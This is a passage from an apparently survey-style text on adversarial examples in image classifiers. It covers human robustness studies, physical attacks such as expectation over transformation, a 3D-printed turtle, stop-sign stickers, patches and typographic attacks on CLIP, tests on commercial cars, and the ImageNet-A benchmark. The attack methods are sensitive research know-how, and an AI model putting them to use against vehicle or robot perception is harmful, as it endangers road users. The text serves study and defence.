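The correction raises the network's score by almost 6 percentage points but leaves it 17 points behind people. Invalid images therefore explain only part of the gap between robust networks and perfect accuracy.

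### How far to trust the estimate of 90%

All three human raters belonged to the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which probably helped, but they also knew that the images had been attacked and may have expected some to no longer match their labels. Three people are too few to tell how much ordinary viewers would differ. The researchers put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add their answers.

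The number of invalid images also depends on the number of raters. If four raters guess at random among ten classes, there is about a 5% chance that at least two of them pick the right label, which would make the image "valid". With 20 raters, the chance would be about 61%. A larger study would need a different rule, such as requiring a majority.

The three people would probably have made roughly a third of their mistakes on the perturbed images even without the attack. By the paper's figures, they labelled an average of about 64% of the 2,629 perturbed images correctly. This was 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals, which must therefore have been between 85% and 89%. The network had misclassified about 630 of the images even before the attack, so the set contains many difficult photographs. Some of the 727 invalid images may never have been recognisable.

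The assumption about the other 7,371 images makes 90.46% an upper bound on what the raters would have scored on the full set. If they had labelled 97% of those images correctly, the estimate would fall to about 88%. The assumption also favours the network, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among its errors. If 3% of the images it got right had also lost their label, removing them would lower its corrected score only slightly, from 79.49% to about 79.0%.

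The estimate also matches the plateau of about 90% that the scaling law predicts for networks, but that prediction is uncertain by several percentage points, so the match is weak evidence that both figures have the same cause.

None of these objections affects the basic finding that changes of up to 8/255 can alter what people see in some CIFAR-10 images, because the paper shows several clear cases. But the share of such images is specific to this network. An attack on a less robust network would need smaller changes to the features people use, and would probably produce fewer invalid images.

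### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

If robust networks rely on features that people use, they might also divide images into categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images designed to make two robust networks disagree. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from lists of numbers, and searched for inputs to it that minimised

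−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

where p₁(A) is the probability that the first network gives to one class, such as "lion", and p₂(B) is the probability that the second gives to another, such as "race car". The sum is close to zero only if both networks are confident in their different answers. The search tried many inputs in each round and moved towards the better ones, without using gradients.

The researchers made 1,008 images in this way, using two convolutional networks and two transformers adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. Sixty participants, ten per image, chose between the two competing labels without a time limit. The table shows how often their choices matched those of the networks and of other people.

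| Compared with a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images designed to make it disagree with another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same networks, on images designed to make two of the others disagree | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, average over all images | 67.3% |
| Another participant, average over all images | 81.3% |

The experiment's design accounts for much of the result in the first row, which looks the most damaging. The two networks being compared always gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. One network could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The near-equal scores show that none of the four was clearly closer to people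 than the others, but four equally human-like networks would also score about 50% each.

The 17 other networks provide stronger evidence, because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to make the images. These networks agreed with people more often than chance but 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. Human uncertainty can't explain this gap, since the comparison between people used the same images. A network's accuracy under attack was not significantly linked to its agreement with people, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest link.

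This comparison still favours people in one respect, because the researchers selected images on which robust networks disagreed, without selecting for disagreement between people. The 17 other networks probably share some of those robust networks' weaknesses. The 67.3% figure therefore applies to a difficult set of images, and agreement on ordinary photographs may be much higher.

The study also doesn't test whether adversarial training makes networks more human-like than ordinary training, because all 21 networks were robust. Earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) suggests that it can. On images designed to make a robust network and a standard one disagree, people tended to agree with the robust network. These findings are compatible. Adversarial training requires stable answers close to the training photographs, which can make a network rely on more of the features people use.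 But it doesn't directly determine whether the network labels an unusual picture, far from any of those photographs, as a lion or a race car.

### What remains of human immunity

Even adversarial perturbations of 2 steps out of 255 can bias people's choices, but the bias is so small that it hardly ever changes the label people give to a clear photograph when they have time to look. It therefore remains largely true that perturbations computed on standard networks fool machines but not people. Perturbations computed on a robust network within the same size limit are more likely to mislead people, as the deceptive CIFAR-10 images show.

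Nobody has measured how robust people are to attacks designed for them. Every perturbation in these experiments came from an artificial network, so people faced only transferred attacks, while the networks usually faced attacks that used their own gradients. The estimate of 90.46% has the same limitation, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. Elsayed and colleagues considered two explanations for why people resist the perturbations better when they have more time to look. Feedback within the brain may make human vision more robust, or people may be vulnerable to other perturbations that attackers can't find using current networks. The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations.

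## A printed turtle and altered road signs that fool networks from many angles

When an attacker alters a real object instead of an image file, the printer, the light, and the camera's distance and angle all affect the pixels that reach the network. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether an altered object could still fool a network as these conditions varied. It can if the attacker designs the alteration to work across a range of conditions, but the alteration usually has to be visible.

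### The dispute over stop signs

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial examples pose little danger to moving cars. They photographed stop signs from a car window and perturbed the pictures with three standard attacks, including the fast gradient sign method with an ε of 51/255, more than six times the usual limit. They then printed the perturbed signs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from two distances, and ran YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, on the photographs. The table shows how often YOLO detected a stop sign.

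| Printed sign | From 0.5 metres | From 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Attack with 20 steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the 20-step attack cut the detection rate by more than half, but at 1.5 metres it made almost no difference. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in the others. The researchers reasoned that a car could ignore an occasional error by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

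The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. One-step perturbations computed on a traffic-sign classifier instead of YOLO had coarser patterns and worked better from further away. At half a metre, YOLO detected 47% of the signs altered this way and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the unaltered ones. Every perturbation was designed for a single picture, and Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could make an example that fools a network under most viewing conditions.

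OpenAI's reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), came five days later, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. It confirmed that ordinary perturbations are fragile. One made a network label a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% undid the effect. OpenAI then computed a perturbation to work on many randomly resized copies of the picture at once, and later added random rotations and shifts. The resulting pictures kept fooling the network as the scale and angle changed.

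### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made this a general method, expectation over transformation, and extended it to solid objects. Let x be the original colours on an object's surface and x′ the altered ones. A transformation t stands for one way of seeing the object, with a certain pose, distance and background, so t(x′) is the picture that reaches the network. The attacker picks a wrong class y and a range of transformations, and looks for the x′ that maximises

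average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖t(x′) − t(x)‖ ]

The first term rises as the network becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second, weighted by the constant λ, penalises visible change. It compares the altered and unaltered objects as they appear in the picture, using a colour scale on which distances roughly match the differences people see.

One step of the calculation for a solid object goes as follows:

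1. Take a batch of 40 views of the object. At least eight are new at each step, and the rest come from the previous batch to save time.
2. Render the object in each view with its current colours. For a fixed view, every pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so a program can work out how each spot on the surface affects each pixel.
3. Give the pictures to the network and compute, for each view, the gradient with respect to the surface colours.
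4. Average the gradients, move the colours a small step in that direction, and keep them within the valid range.

Suppose the slopes for one spot's red value are +0.6, +0.3 and −0.2 in three views. The average is about +0.23, so the step makes the spot redder, even though this weakens the attack in the third view. If the slopes at another spot are +0.5, −0.6 and +0.1, they cancel and its red value doesn't change.

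Because of this cancelling, an alteration that works from many views tends to have a coarser structure than an ordinary perturbation, much of which is fine detail that fits one exact arrangement of pixels. If a perturbation consists of light and dark stripes one pixel wide, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel puts every light stripe where a dark one should be, and the push towards the wrong class becomes an equal push away from it. If the stripes are 20 pixels wide, the same shift leaves 90% of the effect. Averaging over many shifts therefore removes the fine detail and keeps the broad shapes.

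An alteration that works from many views has to be larger than one made for a single view, because the gradients from different views point in different directions and their average is shorter. If the gradients from 40 views were equally long and at right angles to one another, their average would be only 1/√40 as long, or about 16%. A perturbation would then have to be about six times as large to raise the average score by the same amount as one made for a single view. Real views of the same object overlap, so the necessary increase is smaller, but it still grows with the variety of views. Athalye and colleagues note that resisting rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together. No alteration can survive every transformation, since a transformation could, for example, replace each pixel with a random value and leave nothing of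 the object in the picture.

OpenAI's cat pictures show the same progression. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) observed in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the version made to work at many scales had only slightly blurred fur, while the one that also withstood rotation had obvious marks of tampering.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues made white-box attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. In simulation, they altered 1,000 flat images to make the network assign each one a randomly chosen class, and it did so in 96.4% of random views on average. They also altered ten 3D computer models, including a sofa and a taxi, and tried 20 target classes for each. The average success rate was 83.4%, but it was much lower for some of the 200 combinations of model and target class. The visible change per pixel was about 100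 times as large as for the flat images, although the range of views was not the only difference between the two tests.

They then made two of the objects with a colour 3D printer. The printer reproduced colours poorly, so they added random colour errors to the transformations, along with camera noise and changes in brightness. They walked around each object and took 100 photographs. The network had labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

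| Printed object and target class | Target class | Another wrong class | Right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Even when the attack missed its target label, the network rarely labelled the object correctly. It often gave a label related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. People can still clearly recognise the turtle, though its colours have visibly changed.

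In their October paper, Lu and colleagues were puzzled that a network's errors could persist across a range of views. They considered, but did not accept, the explanation that networks train on pictures of objects from many angles. The turtle makes this explanation more plausible. A network that recognises rifles from every side must use features that persist as the view changes, and an attacker can paint some of those features on a shell.

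The turtle is better evidence against the objection about angles than the one about distance. The calculation covered every rotation, but the furthest camera position was only 20% further than the nearest. A car's distance from a stop sign changes far more than that as it approaches.

### Stickers on stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used full-sized road signs, at distances of up to 40 feet (12 metres) in their stationary tests. Their method also averages over many views, but it includes real photographs of a sign from different positions, because a simulation may miss physical effects. It restricts the change to chosen parts of the sign and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

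The researchers tried to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier chose the intended speed limit. They trained LISA-CNN on American signs, with a test accuracy of 91%, and GTSRB-CNN on mainly German signs, with a test accuracy of 95.7%.

| Alteration | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
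| Poster that looks like a faded stop sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers that resemble graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |

The stickers are visible, but Eykholt and colleagues designed them to look like ordinary vandalism so that drivers who noticed them wouldn't suspect an attack. The change couldn't be arbitrarily faint, because a camera has to be able to detect it.

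These rates were measured on pictures that someone had cropped by hand to match the pictures used in the calculation. When the researchers cropped less precisely, the stickers' success in the fixed tests fell to an average of 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The car also never went faster than 20 miles per hour.

Lu and colleagues focused on cropping in their October reply. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole scene before labelling it. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, on the published photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They suggested that this was because detectors draw their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing, and because YOLO uses at least 64 by 64 pixels for each prediction, whereas the sign classifiers used 32 by 32. Lu and colleagues had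 no evidence that any physical pattern could fool a detector.

Two months later, three of the same four researchers fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their attacks worked with physical objects too, though the perturbations had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues also extended their method to YOLO. Lu's group was right that perturbations made for one view are fragile and that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, but cameras are still vulnerable to attacks designed for them.

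### A patch that ignores the rest of the scene

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) covered part of the picture with a colourful patch, without trying to hide it, and left the rest unchanged. They optimised the patch's average effect across different photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so one patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen.

In the main example in "Adversarial Patch", an ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker next to the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A person would still see a banana, with an odd sticker beside it.

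Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because a photograph may contain several things but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item. The patch is a stronger signal for "toaster" than a real toaster is, and in their tests a photograph of a toaster the same size as the patch was much less effective. Patches computed on four networks also worked on a fifth.

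The patch works best within 20 degrees of upright. It also had some effect on a phone app it wasn't designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. It kept much of its effectiveness when disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign. The researchers argue that it may not matter if the patch is easy to notice, because many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and people who do see the patch may take it for art.

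An attacker can also put the alteration on the camera instead of the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that does this and is hard to notice in the picture. The attacker needs access to the camera, which is much harder to get than access to a road sign.

### Written words that mislead CLIP

CLIP labels a picture by comparing it with several written descriptions and choosing the closest match. It also learned to read from its training on captioned pictures. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in several forms, including its written name. In a typographic attack, an attacker activates such a unit by writing the concept's name on something else.

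In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note, and a poodle that it classified as a piggy bank when several dollar signs covered the picture. These individual cases don't show how often the attack works.

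This attack is visible to people, who can read the word too, but it needs no gradient, no access to the network and no special equipment. People aren't fooled because they understand that a note on an apple doesn't change what the apple is.

CLIP makes these errors partly because both of the labels it can choose from, "apple" and "iPod", describe something in the picture. More detailed labels that mention the piece of paper greatly reduce the errors, so CLIP seems to register both the fruit and the note.

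### Four commercial cars

Most attacks on road signs target networks that researchers trained or downloaded themselves. Car makers don't publish theirs, so an attacker has to rely on transfer from another network. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and claimed to be the first to show this.

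A broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, gave very different results. They borrowed or rented four cars from the model years 2023 and 2024. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limit signs, and one, called C2, recognised both. The researchers tried to stop the cars from recognising the signs by adding stickers designed with three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues' method. They computed each attack on two different networks. With five pairs of car and sign type, this made 30 combinations, and they drove past each sign three times.

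The attacks failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and C2 but used different attacks. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research networks. One of the attacks had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars.

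The test was small. A combination that failed three times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 63%, although 84 failures in 90 runs leave little doubt about the overall pattern. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because the original code wasn't available, and they drove at 5 miles per hour on a car park roof in afternoon sun. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, assuming that all of a brand's cars behave like the one tested.

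### From one frame to a whole approach

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the cars keep a sign in memory after recognising it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single recognition is enough to defeat the attack. It makes it easier to plant a false one, because a single false detection is enough. If an attack succeeds with probabilities f₁, …, fₘ at m separate moments during the approach, the two success rates are

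hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

planting a false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling the network at each of five moments during an approach, it will hide a real sign at all five moments on only 3% of approaches, but it will cause the network to detect a false sign at least once on 97% of them.

The researchers applied the first formula to stop signs photographed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Here they tested each attack on the network it was made for.

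| Attack | Frames in which the network missed the sign | Estimated share of approaches with the sign hidden |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that remembers the signs it has detected would nearly always detect the sign before passing it. An average over frames hides this, and it would also hide the danger of false signs, which the tests on the four cars didn't cover. The second formula gives SIB a success rate of 64.2% for making networks it wasn't computed for detect a false sign, compared with 12.4% for hiding a real one from them.

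The formulas treat each moment as independent, but an attack that works now will probably work again a moment later, so the first formula may overstate how hard hiding is. The number of moments is also uncertain, because the researchers only know that one second of visibility is long enough for a car to store a sign in memory.

Memory can't explain most of the attacks' failures on the road, either. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, had memory. A simpler explanation is that the attacks transferred poorly to the cars' own networks.

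### From a missed sign to a wrong action

Combining information across frames doesn't reliably stop attacks. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks on self-driving cars harder, but carefully designed examples still succeed. The majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed would not have stopped the stickers that fooled a classifier in 84.8% of frames.

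None of these results shows what a vehicle would do. Wang and colleagues checked whether the sign appeared on the driver's display, not whether the car braked. Some attacks they count as failures could still be dangerous. If RP2 hides a stop sign until the car is 20 metres away, the display will show the sign before the car passes it. But a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 13 metres to stop even with hard braking, so the driver or the software would have little time to react. However, a sign that the software misses is harmless if an attentive driver sees it.

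### Machines guided by vision-language models

Some newer vehicles and robots use vision-language models to interpret a scene or plan a task. Li and colleagues' survey of AI systems that act in the physical world warns that an error in perception can spread to reasoning, planning and movement. Its table on visual perception lists 14 physical attacks, five of them from 2024 or later. Three of those five used a driving simulator, and two used existing image collections. The table may leave out some real-world tests, since it lists only datasets for the method of Eykholt and colleagues, who also drove past real signs. The table's only attack on CLIP's image encoder, from 2025, is purely digital.

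The earlier attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 altered image files directly, so they don't fill this gap. To misdirect a robot, an alteration would also have to work when seen through a camera and keep working as the robot moves, and the robot's plan would have to depend on the object that the model misread.

Written words may fool a network from different distances and angles more easily than computed patterns do, because people design lettering to stay legible under those changes. A model that is good at reading text will also read misleading signs accurately. A vehicle can't ignore all text, because it needs to read real road signs. It has to work out which words apply to it, and better letter recognition doesn't solve that problem.

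## ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that fool classifiers

The attacks in the previous sections all alter something, such as pixel values or the surface of a sign. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that people can usually label but that classifiers of the time nearly always got wrong. A newly trained ResNet-50 labeled 2.17% of them correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

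### How the researchers chose the photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such that a mix-up between any two would be a gross error. Taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is forgivable, but taking a Persian cat for a candle isn't. They avoided classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes that often form the backdrop to something else, such as "valley". Then they went through four steps:

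1. For each class, download photographs that users had labelled or tagged, from the wildlife site iNaturalist, from Flickr and through the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. Delete the photograph if either network labels any crop correctly or gives the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. Keep at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, so that common ones such as Persian cat and lynx don't fill the set.
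4. Select clear photographs by hand that show only one of the classes.

Graduate students spent several months selecting the photographs, and memorised the classes so that they would notice when a photograph also showed an object from another class.

The researchers downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs and used the two networks to discard 89% of them as too easy, which left 8,925. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students picked 80, though hundreds more would have qualified. Because the filter removed the easy photographs, an accuracy of 2% on the rest doesn't measure how often a network fails on wildlife photographs in general.

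The researchers estimated that their own students classified about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Flawed labels or photographs may explain some of the remaining errors. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found a photograph labelled "ambulance" that contains no ambulance, and another labelled "pug" that also shows a Rottweiler. But their volunteers removed only 127 of the 7,500 photographs for such reasons, or because nobody could recognise the object even when told what it was.

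A companion set, ImageNet-O, tests whether a network can recognise that something is unfamiliar. It contains 2,000 images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a *Tyrannosaurus* for a network whose only dinosaur class is triceratops. A network should have low confidence on these images, but the set includes only those on which a ResNet-50 was confident.

### What the networks got wrong

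The table gives results for networks that had no part in the filtering. Random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| VGG-16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152, a ResNet that processes features at several scales | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and found some recurring errors. Networks applied labels too broadly, labelling tricycles as bicycles or digital clocks as calculators. They also relied on things that often accompany a class in photographs, predicting nails from wood, shovels from snow, and a hummingbird from a hummingbird feeder. Some errors had no obvious logic. A classifier switched between unrelated labels in successive frames of a swimming alligator, and other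 pictures of the animal were labelled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

### Why the failures carry over to other networks

The photographs in ImageNet-A fool both convolutional networks and vision transformers, even though nobody fitted them to any network's gradient. A computed perturbation, by contrast, can fail on a second network because the attacker has fitted it to the gradient of the first.

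Selection alone can produce this effect. Suppose one photograph in ten is hard, with a 95% chance that any given network mislabels it, and the rest are easy, with a 3% chance. A network would then get 12.2% of all photographs wrong, and 78% of those would be hard ones. A second network that played no part in the selection would get about 75% of those misclassified photographs wrong. Requiring failure on ten crops and two networks makes the selection stricter.

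The same photographs are hard for different networks, most likely because the networks learned from the same training set. If most training photographs of nails show them in wood, any network can lower its loss by learning to associate wood with nails, and a photograph of something else on a wooden floor may then fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues explained the transfer of perturbations in a similar way, but here people can see the shared patterns.

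However, errors don't always transfer between models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a language test built by similar filtering, where the errors of the language model BERT didn't reliably carry over to the weaker GPT-1.

The failures are also too varied to fix with a few examples. A ResNet-50 trained further on 80% of ImageNet-A still got less than 2% of the other 20% right. The training photographs numbered only about 30 per class, so a much larger collection of hard photographs might still help.

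### An earlier meaning of the term

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues had already used the term "natural adversarial" in a different sense in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016). They trained 40 networks, each to recognise one facial attribute, such as whether the person is young. They called a misclassified photograph a natural adversarial image if an imperceptible perturbation would make the network label it *correctly*. Nearly 73% of the misclassified training images met this definition.

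This meaning depends on how close a photograph lies to one network's decision boundary, regardless of whether other networks also misclassify it. Most ImageNet-A photographs would probably qualify, as would many ordinary errors, because a small perturbation can push a standard network towards almost any label, including the right one.

### Background and the size of the object

Li and colleagues noticed that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than those in ImageNet and to have more cluttered, less usual surroundings. For example, ImageNet mostly shows stingrays in water, while ImageNet-A has some lying on the shore. The researchers then ran 100 random photographs through Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a label. In about 70% of the network's errors, the region highlighted for the wrong label didn't overlap the object.

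If the background misleads the network, finding the object first should help. Li and colleagues trained a detector, Faster R-CNN, on ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, and used the label of its most confident box as the answer. They didn't have the resources to train a detector around EfficientNet-B7, a stronger classifier, so they had a smaller detector propose 20 regions, labelled each one with EfficientNet-B7, and used the most confident label. In a separate test, ten volunteers cropped the objects by hand.

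| Classifier | Whole photograph | Object located by a detector | Object cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.91% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 7.43% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.70% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

The first column shows results for the first two networks on photographs enlarged to match the detector's resolution. According to Li and colleagues, 53.95% was the best result for any model trained only on ImageNet. Locating the object contributed only about 9 of those percentage points. Most of the rest came from the classifier, which had been trained with AdvProp, a method that adds adversarial examples to the ordinary training images.

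Cropping removes background, but enlarging the crop to fill the network's input also makes the object larger. To separate the two effects, the researchers grouped the crops by size and ran each group through a ResNet-50 at a resolution that kept the object at about its original size. Accuracy rose from 0% to 16.94%. Enlarging every crop to the standard size raised it to 25.17%. The researchers attribute the first gain mainly to removing the background and the second to the larger object.

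The first gain is probably an overestimate. The ResNet-50 started at 0% because the filter had removed every photograph it got right, so almost any change to the input would have produced some correct answers by chance. EfficientNet-B7 is better evidence because it was not used in the filtering. Hand-cropping raised its accuracy by 11 points, but it still mislabelled half of the cropped objects, so the background explains only some of the errors.

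The researchers also made a harder set, ImageNet-A-Plus, from 3,286 cropped photographs that a ResNet-50 still got wrong. One person labelled 79.5% of a sample correctly and another 76.7%, while the best network scored 49.57% on the full set. At least one of the two people was right on 92% of the sample, so most of these objects are recognisable. The comparison slightly favours people, because the researchers had excluded two other participants who scored below 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

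### Texture

Hendrycks and colleagues also suspected that networks rely too much on colour and texture. One remedy is to train on photographs repainted with the textures of artworks, so that texture no longer predicts the label. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Either texture isn't the main problem or this training doesn't stop networks from relying on it.

Tests on object detectors suggest that texture matters more than background. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) searched the large public OpenImages collection for photographs that the detector EfficientDet-D7 got wrong with more than 80% confidence. Human annotators then removed mislabelled, blurry and partly hidden objects, leaving 7,934 images. The detector had mistaken a shark for an aeroplane, a coin for a clock and a rhinoceros for an elephant. Lau and colleagues shuffled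 small patches inside an object's bounding box and found that detectors depended heavily on local texture. Replacing the background made little difference.

The two findings on background can both be true. A detector labels the contents of a box, which excludes most of the background, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole picture. The annotators also kept only objects that a person could identify at once, which are less likely to be tiny or lost in clutter.

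### Zooming in

Standard preprocessing shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then keeps only the central 224 by 224 pixels, so a distant fox may occupy very few of them. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that enlarging each photograph before taking the central crop raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from almost zero to 14.58%. The accuracy of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, rose from 9.64% to 24.69%.

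Zooming in on the centre works because photographers tend to put their subject there. Taesiri and colleagues compared crops around nine positions in each photograph and counted how often at least one zoom level gave the right answer. On ImageNet-A, the centre scored about 25 percentage points higher than the worst position. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the gap was at most about 5 points. A new method could therefore score higher on ImageNet-A just by concentrating on the centre, without getting any better at recognising unusual objects.

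The researchers also tried 324 combinations of position and zoom, and counted a photograph as solved if any of them gave the right label. The ResNet-50 scored 66.68% by this measure, but guessing each of the 200 classes in turn would score 100%. Their result with 36 combinations is more informative, because the network scored 55.68%, while guessing 36 different classes at random would score 18%. This figure is still somewhat inflated, because they picked the 36 combinations that worked best on the test photographs.

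In practice, the right crop isn't known in advance. When researchers made a ResNet-50 adjust its weights to give consistent, confident answers across 16 random crops of each photograph, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 0% to 1.31%. So the network can recognise many of the objects in a well-chosen crop, but it can't reliably find that crop itself.

### Does the filter exaggerate the difficulty?

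A test made of one network's mistakes is biased against that network, and possibly against similar ones. In Taesiri and colleagues' results, AlexNet is almost 20 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but more accurate on ImageNet-A, at 1.75% against 0.21%. This reversal must come from the filter, which kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

The distortion is small in absolute terms for networks of that generation. A ResNet-50 trained from a new random start scored 2.17%, and AlexNet and VGG-16, which have quite different designs, scored below 3%. AlexNet and VGG-16 would have done much better if the photographs had been hard only for ResNets.

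The bias is easier to see in a test set built from a strong model's errors. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard by searching several test sets for images that one version of CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops of each image, and found 10,980. The table gives accuracy with a single standard crop.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, used as the filter | 1.86% |
| The same CLIP model at a higher resolution | 2.02% |
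| AlexNet | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.74% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a separately trained model of the same design | 15.60% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 39.00% |

These results don't show that AlexNet, from 2012, recognises objects better than CLIP. The model most closely related to the filter is at nearly the same disadvantage as the filter itself. OpenCLIP is at less of a disadvantage, though it only just beats the ResNet-50. The researchers also estimate that 14.7% of the labels are wrong or doubtful, so some answers counted as errors in the table may be correct.

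Researchers who work on language tests have found the same problem. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that a model never rose in the rankings when the filter used the same pretrained model, and that such a test can be unfairly hard for it. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering removes whatever the filter model already does well, so the remaining examples may no longer cover the skill the test is meant to measure. It suggests comparing systems by how hard it is to find valid failures for each. For image classifiers, that would mean running the dragonfly search separately against each network and counting the photographs that remain.

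### Larger and more varied training data

How much extra training data helps depends on the kind of data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scenes, and then on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 1.56%, slightly lower than without Places365. Training first on ImageNet-21K instead, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, raised accuracy to 11.41%.

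CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the internet, which show objects in many more settings and styles than ImageNet does. The table compares CLIP with networks trained on ImageNet. The figures for the smaller CLIP model come from *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Taesiri and colleagues.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
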